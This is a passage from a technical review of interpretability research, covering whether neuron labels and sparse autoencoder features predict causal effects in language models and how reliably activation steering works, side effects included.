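In the intervention mode, they chose two tasks for each of six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. For places, one task is to complete "The capital of Canada is". The researchers swapped in the activations that a set of neurons has for another country, and checked whether the model named that country's capital instead. They did this for 256 pairs of inputs per task, with three ways of choosing the neurons:

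- Neurons with the highest GPT-4 scores for a label that mentions the concept did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. Numbers were the exception, with a better result than random.
- Neurons whose activations best separated the concept's words from other words in the test sentences did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.
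- Random neurons had an effect only when the researchers swapped many of them.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

The second group also came from observation alone, without measuring effects. Observation can therefore find neurons that matter, at least in the first layer and when the observer uses the same sentences as the test. The GPT-4 labels were poor descriptions.

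Only neurons that distinguish one country from another can pass the swap test. A neuron that fires equally for every country would deserve the label "countries", but swapping its value for Canada with its value for France would change nothing, because the two values are the same. The failure therefore shows that people can't use labels of this kind to choose neurons that will turn "Ottawa" into "Paris", but it doesn't show that every labelled neuron is useless to the model.

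Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project and is now at the company Goodfire, sampled 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2026 with the help of newer AI tools. He estimated that about 70% have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret 1.7%. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he put the figure near 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

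One of Cammarata's examples is an image neuron that fires on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Earlier researchers took it for a random mixture, but he thinks it detects pointed shapes. Mu and Andreas's neuron for vertical rails is a similar case.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The blogger thezvi adds in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new percentages aren't comparable. Better labels would improve results in the observational mode, but they wouldn't by themselves show how the neurons affect the output.

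### What a neuron responds to and what it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured this difference with an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron according to its label and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplify the neuron while its model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same for two random neurons. A judge model then reads the three sets of text and guesses which one matches the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

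They compared three ways of writing labels. The usual one shows an AI model the texts that activate the neuron most. The other two describe the output:

1. Multiply the neuron's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word. The result is a list of words that the neuron promotes or suppresses. This takes one multiplication and no text at all.
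2. Amplify the neuron on 32 random prompts and list the words whose scores change most.

Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and the other two kinds did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 points in each case. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. But for features in the same layers as the neurons, the judge picked the right text on the output test only 45% to 50% of the time, even with the best labels.

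To see how the two kinds of label relate, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both labels for 100 sparse autoencoder features:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They included only features whose labels had passed both tests, so a wider sample would probably show less agreement.

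Labels made from the weights, like those of Neo and colleagues' next-token neurons, don't depend on a probing dataset. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) extend the idea to neurons that promote several concepts at once. They noticed that a neuron with one coherent concept affects a few words very strongly and most words hardly at all, and they search for rotations of the weights that have this property. But weight-based labels can describe only concepts that words express, and they work worse in early layers because many later steps come between the neuron and the output.

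The sign of the change matters too. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and either can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, found that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. Flipping the sign of such a neuron's activation may therefore switch on a different function instead of switching off the labelled one. Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18 doesn't have this problem, because it replaces negative activations with zero.

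### Neurons chosen by their estimated effect

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, started from the output. Their first task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the margin is the score for "have" minus the score for "has". For each neuron, they estimated

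effect = (activation with "secretaries" − activation with "secretary") × (change in margin per unit of activation).

If a neuron outputs 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and each unit of output adds 0.2 to the margin, its estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. One backward pass through the network gives the effect per unit of output for every neuron. Arora and colleagues improved the estimate by treating the network's nonlinear steps as linear during that pass. They averaged the estimates over 300 pairs of sentences and kept the neurons with the largest averages.

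They then tested the chosen set, called a circuit, on 40 new pairs by setting every neuron outside it to its average. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (margin with the circuit only − margin with no neurons) / (full margin − margin with no neurons),

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full margin is 4, the margin with no neurons is 0 and the circuit alone gives 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

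About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and Arora and colleagues describe about 100 as enough to control the behaviour. They count a neuron separately at each word of the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons is smaller.

Using the outputs of each layer, after the model has mixed its neurons back together, took about 100 times as many units as using the neurons before mixing. This may help explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues, who studied a layer's output, found BERT's units no more meaningful than random directions.

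Few people would have found the agreement neurons by reading labels. The neuron with the largest estimated effect has an automatic label about occurrences of "it" and "may". The label of neuron 4140 in layer 17 is about words for qualities or categories, but when Arora and colleagues read the texts that activate it most, they found plural nouns in several languages. Labels that are too vague for choosing neurons can still help researchers find texts worth reading once the neurons are chosen.

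The estimated effect of a neuron can also be wrong. In the experiments that motivate its method, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) tested some of the 16 neurons with the largest estimated positive effect, and some of them lowered the score of the correct word.

The score also didn't change in proportion to the strength of the intervention. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks units both by how well their activations separate two kinds of question and by how much removing them hurts the answer. The two rankings can disagree, so activations alone may not show which units the answer depends on.

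### Steps in a chain of reasoning

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons passed the threshold for estimated effect on the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand for their particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

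The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fit their labels, but intervening on the "state" group didn't change it. The researchers chose one multiplier for each group, which made it somewhat easier for the interventions to succeed.

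They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions in their set. Its label is about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. For most questions, changing the neuron's strength made the model answer with the state instead of the capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin". The label describes where the neuron fires, and nobody could have been sure from it that the neuron determines whether the model answers with the capital or the state.

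### How much of a group is necessary

Yavuz describes a similar demonstration from Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons linked to the film lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24 and makes the model answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons leaves it at 0.91. This shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are needed or that no other neurons would have the same effect.

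Yavuz studied this with groups of 12 neurons in three small models from different developers, because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz chose neurons by their effect and replaced their activations with those from asking only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the first step's answer (here "Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, but replacing the activations of random neurons never had that effect.

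Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. For some other questions, one neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model was less confident to begin with, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data.

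The effects held when Yavuz rephrased a question, and the subsets ranked in nearly the same order. On other questions, changing the same neurons cut the model's margin by only 9% to 18%, whereas on the original question it reversed the margin. Part of the effect on the original question was general disruption, because activations from an unrelated question also cut the margin by 85% to 92%. A label such as "Lion King neurons" may therefore hold for one question and its rewordings but not be a reliable guide to controlling the model on other questions.

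### Whether the results conflict

Huang and colleagues' failure and Arora and colleagues' success look contradictory until one sees how each experiment chose its neurons.

| Experiment | What chose the neurons | Number changed together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, generator | Labels (IoU with trees) | 20 | 53% less tree area |
| Huang and colleagues | Labels (GPT-4 score) | 1% of a layer or more | About the same as random neurons on most tasks |
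| Bau and colleagues, classifier | Measured effect | 20 | Ski resort accuracy falls close to chance |
| Arora and colleagues, agreement | Estimated effect | About 200 | Nearly all of the behaviour |
| Arora and colleagues, Dallas | Estimated effect, then labels | 23, in six groups | Five groups change the answer |
| Yavuz | Estimated and measured effect | 12 | Answer changes in 28 of 32 cases |

Huang and colleagues asked whether a label leads to neurons that have the labelled effect, whereas Arora and colleagues asked whether a small set of neurons accounts for a behaviour and read the labels later. A few hundred neurons can determine a behaviour even if their labels don't identify them, as in the agreement circuit. Even the Dallas experiment used labels only to sort through neurons that already had a large estimated effect.

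The one real disagreement is that Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changes behaviour, while Arora and colleagues did. The models differ in age and size, but the tests differ more. The "say a capital" neuron probably has a similar activation for every question about capitals, so swapping its value between questions about Canada and France would do little. Arora and colleagues instead turned it up and down, which tests its effect on whether the model names a capital, not on which one. The same neuron could therefore fail the swapping test and pass this one.

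None of these experiments chose neurons by a formula with connectives. Choosing them that way would still require measuring what each neuron does to the output, and that measurement is already enough to identify the neurons worth changing. The formula could then help predict when a change will matter, because removing a neuron that is already off does nothing. To do this, it would have to cover most of the inputs that turn the neuron on, and the average formula for the ResNet-18's strongest activations covers far fewer.

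## How consistently steering works in language models

The largest measurements of control through a model's internal concepts come from experiments that steer language models by adding a direction to the activations, across dozens of behaviours or hundreds of concepts. These experiments don't involve formulas, and mostly don't involve single neurons. The results still matter for formulas, because anyone who uses a formula to change a model also expects the same change to have much the same effect on every input and to leave other behaviours alone. In this section, an intervention is stable if its effect stays the same from one input to the next, with the model and the direction held fixed.

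### From neurons to features

Many researchers gave up on single neurons because features from sparse autoencoders looked easier to interpret. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) argued for this view using Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer, then compared the features with neurons.

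For a random sample of features, the researchers searched all earlier layers for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with each feature's. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower, so most features don't closely match any single neuron. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, then wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. It also rated how well activating texts matched the explanation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). On this test of specificity, random features again scored higher than random neurons from the preceding layer.

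Specificity corresponds to La Rosa and colleagues' activation coverage. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring the counterpart of detection accuracy, so a feature with high specificity could still miss most mentions of its concept. If Cammarata is right that newer tools can interpret most neurons, the gap between features and neurons may also have narrowed.

Steering gave the most striking results. When the researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for errors in code made the model report an error in a correct program, and strongly lowering it made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the bug. The explanations came only from the texts that activate the features, so these are the kind of successes Mu and Andreas hoped for. But they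 are selected examples, at strengths far beyond those the model produces by itself, and they don't show how often steering a feature has the effect expected from its label.

### How to make and measure a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers build from contrasting examples, without an autoencoder. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common recipe:

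1. Write many questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Randomise which of them is "(A)" and which is "(B)".
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter added, and record one layer's activations at that letter.
3. Subtract the activations for the other answer from those for the matching answer, and average the differences over all the questions.

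The average is the steering vector, v. To steer, the experimenter adds λv to the activations at the last position of a new question, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ should suppress the behaviour.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each question by subtracting the model's score for the other answer from its score for the matching answer. They repeated this for seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. Here are two made-up questions at three strengths:

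| Strength λ | Score difference, question 1 | Score difference, question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Steerability | 1.5 | −0.7 |

The vector pushes the model in the wrong direction on question 2, but a researcher who reported only the average steerability of 0.4 would call it a success.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions in 40 datasets on traits such as sycophancy, truthfulness and various personas, using the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and some questions always had a negative slope. These questions, which the researchers call anti-steerable, made up almost half of several datasets.

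Part of the variation came from the answer format. For some behaviours, the vector worked better when the matching answer was "(B)", and for others when it was "(A)". Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" mattered too. Balancing the training examples across all these options did not remove the problem. In many datasets, the format left most of the variation unexplained.

The vectors transferred fairly well to new prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then compared how steerable each dataset was with and without them. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the datasets were in the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated. But on average, the vectors worked less well with the new prompts. They also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. That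 is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour that it doesn't already show.

The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models (a rank correlation of 0.77), so steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. Both models are now old and small, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than writing free text.

### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

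Tan and colleagues documented that steering is unreliable but did not fully explain why. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the causes in the activations each vector is computed from, using the same Llama model and 36 datasets of the same kind.

One cause of inconsistent steering is disagreement between the examples. Suppose two questions give the activation differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so it describes neither question well. Braun found that datasets whose differences agreed more had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

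The other predictor is separability. Braun projected every activation onto the steering vector's direction and measured the distance between matching and non-matching answers, relative to their spread. The two groups hardly overlapped for the most steerable behaviours but overlapped heavily for the least steerable. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

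A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the inconsistent steering, because most vectors from 150 examples already had a similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500. Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Since different directions for one concept can have similar effects, the nearly unrelated directions that Ramaswamy and colleagues got from different datasets are a little less worrying.

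Researchers can calculate both predictors before steering, which helps in choosing which behaviours to try to steer. But the predictors describe a whole dataset and don't show which questions the vector will push the wrong way. The evidence for them consists of correlations from one model.

### Steering against prompting

Prompting can also change a language model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning across 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The task was to make the model work a concept into its answer to an ordinary request.

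A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency).

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero anywhere scores 0. A model that repeats "bridge" over and over therefore gets nothing, however well it includes the concept. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect whether a text contains the concept. These are averages over two layers in each model:

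| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
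| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering, but the comparison between detection and steering scores is more relevant to formulas, because a formula search also selects for detection. The classifier detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detects a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

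For every method that adds a direction, the score for following the request fell steadily as steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, the concept score also fell once the strength was high enough.

Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores on AxBench 48% to 70% above those of the best rival steering method. Prompting still scores higher there, perhaps because explicit instructions work best for topics, which are easy to ask for. On tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, the new method beat prompting in all three models. The method also needs tuning for each concept, by trying settings and measuring the results. This tuning adds 0.14 to 0.19 to its AxBench scores.

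### Choosing features by their effect

Autoencoder features did poorly partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose them. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely both track the input and drive the output, so they picked better ones by scoring each feature's effect on the output. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. The score is the rise in probability of the most favoured word among the 20 that the feature's weights promote, adjusted for that word's rank. Computing it takes one run of the model per feature.

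One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model activates on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at a moderate strength had no visible effect, and at a high strength the model repeated "school" as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. At too high a strength, the model only repeated "hair".

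On AxBench, dropping the features with an output score below 0.1 raised the autoencoder's score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. LoRA scored about 0.6 in both layers and prompting about 1.07. The filtered average somewhat overstates the features' performance because it leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, and steering towards those concepts requires another method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the highest statistical association with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering towards it.

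Better labels can improve steering as much as measuring the output directly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with the tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched each feature to a tag using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is, and kept the 50 best matches that passed further filters. With labels from several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA on AxBench, but worse than prompting.

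This procedure is close to Network Dissection, because it compares a unit's activity with human annotations and keeps the best overlap. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran it without the output score, and the results were only modestly worse. Labels from activations alone can therefore predict effects, at least for the best matches in a large collection of features. This is the most encouraging result here for formulas, but it contrasts with AxBench, where better detection didn't improve steering. Selection may explain the difference, because AxBench needed a feature for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the clearest pairs.

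They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products, but they value it as a check on labels. If amplifying a feature produces the concept in its label, the label is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, as many labels were in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment with BERT.

### Side effects on other behaviours

AxBench checks for damage only by testing whether the answer is fluent and follows the request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes evaluations of side effects as fragmented, with each benchmark covering a few kinds of damage. The widest single measurement is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which steered three models (Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 7B) and scored every answer on 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal.

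They made a vector for each behaviour from contrasting prompts and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were made for, which left 52, 52 and 47 for the three models. For each vector, they found the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, then generated 20 answers to each of 96 prompts, spread over five strengths. This took about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. A vector's side effect on another behaviour is the slope of that behaviour's score against steering strength.

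Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation, in which many vectors make the model either more elaborate or more terse, regardless of their intended effect.

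Side effects also aren't symmetrical. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The similarity between two vectors' directions, a popular shortcut for predicting side effects, can't predict these opposite signs because it is the same whichever vector is used to steer. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with its actual effect on refusal, so low similarity isn't evidence that a vector won't affect refusal.

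### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered answers. They trained a linear probe for each behaviour, which estimates the behaviour's score from the activations in a later layer, and a matrix W that estimates how activations change between the steered layer and that later layer. If vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ the probe for another behaviour,

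forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ.

For example, suppose the vector is (1, 0) and the probe for concision is (0.4, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.4, so comparing them directly predicts a more concise model. But if W turns the vector into (0.5, 0.8) by the later layer, the dot product is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, which predicts a less concise model.

Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours whose side effects they had held back. For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. For new steering vectors, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was only 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Measurements repeated on different prompts correlated at 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the structure in the side effects is real,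 but the forecast doesn't capture it.

The method doesn't predict how much each behaviour will change. Each behaviour's average change under other vectors is a better guide to which behaviours will change most, but measuring it requires many steering experiments. The tests also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that a probe can recognise well. All the results depend on a judge model's scores. A second judge model agreed closely with these scores, but blind human ratings reproduced their ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

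*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) made similar forecasts for individual autoencoder features, using statistics such as how crowded a feature's surroundings are and how strongly its direction affects the model's word scores. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured stability and collateral. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in word scores on one text and the average change over all texts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that shift noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the word scores.

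Duan then ranked features held out from the fitting and steered the predicted-clean and predicted-messy groups on new texts. The forecast columns give the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, and the last two columns give the averages for the clean and messy groups, in that order. The forecasts treat effects in opposite directions as less stable, but the group averages ignore the sign.

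| Model | Forecast, stability | Forecast, number of features shifted | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

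The forecasts beat simple baselines, such as how often a feature fires, in every model, but their practical value is modest. The clean group did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small, and the most useful statistic differed between models. In the two larger models, even the clean features had a stability of about 0.2, so adding the same direction changed the word scores in largely different ways on different texts. Duan used one steering strength for the main experiments, and a higher strength might give more uniform effects.

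The steering strength a feature needs is hard to predict. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest strength at which a feature raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55 in a 9-billion-weight Gemma model but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking didn't help predict the actual strength. In a late layer of the Gemma model, 46% of the features never produced the 10-point increase within the range tested.

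Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded features are easy to steer because steering them also affects neighbouring features that favour the same behaviour. Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 small also disturb more features downstream. If both results hold in one model, the easiest features to steer would be among those that disturb the most features downstream.

### Whether a forecast is enough for control

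Steering can be useful without working every time, just as a doctor can sensibly prescribe a drug that helps seven patients in ten if the doctor knows the odds and checks on the patient. By that standard, steering is partly predictable. A developer can estimate in advance which behaviours have a clean direction, which features are likely to affect the output and which side effects to look for, and can skip the unpromising cases.

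These forecasts cover groups of inputs, though, while someone who steers a model gets one answer at a time. Ong and colleagues forecast a side effect averaged over 96 prompts, and Braun's predictors describe whole datasets. An average can have the right sign while almost half of the inputs move the other way. When a developer steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, those inputs are worse than ones that steering doesn't affect, because the model becomes more likely to comply. A forecast of several side effects is also less likely to be completely right than a forecast of one. If a forecast flags four side effects, has a 78% chance of getting each direction right, and makes independent errors, the chance that all four are right is 0.78⁴, or 37%.

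Part of the apparent control also comes from trial and error. In AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, and the newest steering methods, researchers pick the steering strength that worked best on a few trial requests. This is reasonable for building a product, but it means success depends on measured effects as well as on the label. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can control model behaviour systematically and predictably.

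With a useful forecast, a developer would know on which inputs steering will work and on which it will have the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues' finding about answer formats already gives a crude forecast, since a condition such as "the matching answer is Yes AND its letter is B" separates questions that steer well from questions that don't. Mu and Andreas's search could look for such conditions automatically if it labeled each input by whether steering moved the model's output the intended way, instead of by whether a neuron was on. The formula would then describe the effect of steering directly, but it would be just as vulnerable to near-ties and changes of dataset as a formula for a neuron.

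## How to test whether control is reliable

Steering works on some inputs and backfires on others, and nobody knows how often interventions based on a formula would backfire. This section calls control reliable if someone can write down an intervention's effect before trying it, and such predictions come true at a known rate on inputs that weren't used to make them. Each part of the test below has precedents, but nobody seems to have run the whole test on a logical formula.

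### A prediction that could fail

Mu and Andreas's neuron 483 has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". If this neuron pushes the network towards the answer "swimming hole", a researcher could predict that, among pictures the network calls swimming holes, switching the neuron off will change the answer for at least 30% of those where the formula is true and at most 5% of those where it is false. These percentages are invented, but a test could show that such a prediction is wrong.

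| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the formula, the intervention, the predicted effect and the result that would count as a failure | A story that someone makes up afterwards to fit the result |
| 2. Freeze all of these, and the activation threshold, before looking at the test inputs | Settings that someone adjusts until something works |
| 3. Score the frozen formula on a second annotated dataset | A formula that describes the first collection of images rather than the neuron |
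| 4. Intervene at several strengths, including values the neuron reaches by itself | An effect that reverses, or that appears only far outside the network's normal range |
| 5. Repeat with random neurons, rival formulas and a plain prompt | General disturbance, a formula no better than its near-ties, and control that one sentence of instructions would provide |
| 6. Measure other behaviours, and inputs the network already got right | Side effects |
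| 7. Repeat on a retrained or fine-tuned copy | Control that works only for one set of weights |

Freezing matters because you can't test an idea on the data that suggested it. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) distinguishes these two uses of data and lists precedents for the usual controls, such as random directions, matched magnitudes and shuffled inputs. None of the 20 papers it reviews met all the conditions it set for itself.

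Comparing rival formulas requires inputs on which they disagree. The two nearly tied formulas for neuron 45 of the ResNet-18 make opposite predictions about manufactured homes, so a researcher would learn more from twenty pictures of those homes than from another thousand on which the formulas agree.

Intervening on random neurons shows how easily any disturbance to the network moves the output. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which intervenes on neurons to find out when a language model can stop reasoning, uses this as a strict filter and discards any case where random interventions also move the output a lot, even if the chosen neurons have a much larger effect. The comparison doesn't need many random neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test against random alternatives is valid with any number of draws, which only limits how small the p-value can get. With 20 random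 neurons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the labelled neuron reaches it by beating all 20. Yavuz's neurons beat random ones without carrying any information about the question, so the researcher should also swap in activations from other inputs.

An image classifier takes no instructions, so the baseline, in place of a plain prompt, is an edit chosen without looking inside the network, as in Gandelsman and colleagues' comparison. Forecasts like those of Ong and colleagues can suggest where to look first for side effects.

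### Minus signs in five language models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran much of this test on a direction in language models. They studied solutions in which a model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign and then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The tasks were 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts, a method from calculus.

One study used 1,000 cases to choose the layers to act on, the direction that represents "minus" and the pass marks for six predictions per model. It fixed these choices before testing 2,253 new cases. Each test replayed a model's own solution up to the sign, subtracted the direction at one of three strengths and checked which sign the model then preferred. Of the 29 predictions that could be scored, 23 came true. A random direction of the same size changed 1 sign in 923.

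These are the shares of signs that changed at the highest strength on the determinant task:

| Model | Wrong minus signs | Correct minus signs | Correct plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

The second column shows that the intervention removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong, and that in four of the five models it changed a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones. From the first column alone, it would seem to repair mistakes in those four models, which is the error Step 6 is meant to catch.

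The models also differed far more in their response to steering than their internal maps suggested. In all five, most wrong signs formed in the last quarter of the layers. Phi-4 had the highest share, at 97% to 100%, but was also the hardest to steer. Across models and tasks, the intervention changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs in the new cases. Before scoring those cases, Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that Phi-4 would be hard to steer. They attribute this to about 15 layers that all write the same sign, and to that sign's large lead over the alternative.

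Their broader explanation is less convincing. They propose that layers that always push towards minus are easy to steer, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen are hard to steer. But Llama has the clearest amplifier of the five models, and the intervention changed 21 of its 26 wrong minus signs in integration by parts, the highest share of any model when old and new cases are combined. For now, people have to try an intervention on a model to find out whether it works. The results cover only the sign, because at high strength the models' full solutions often ended without a readable answer.

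### Scores that can't recognise a bad label

Step 3 requires a score that falls when the formula is wrong, but many popular scores don't fall. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the problem with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
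|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
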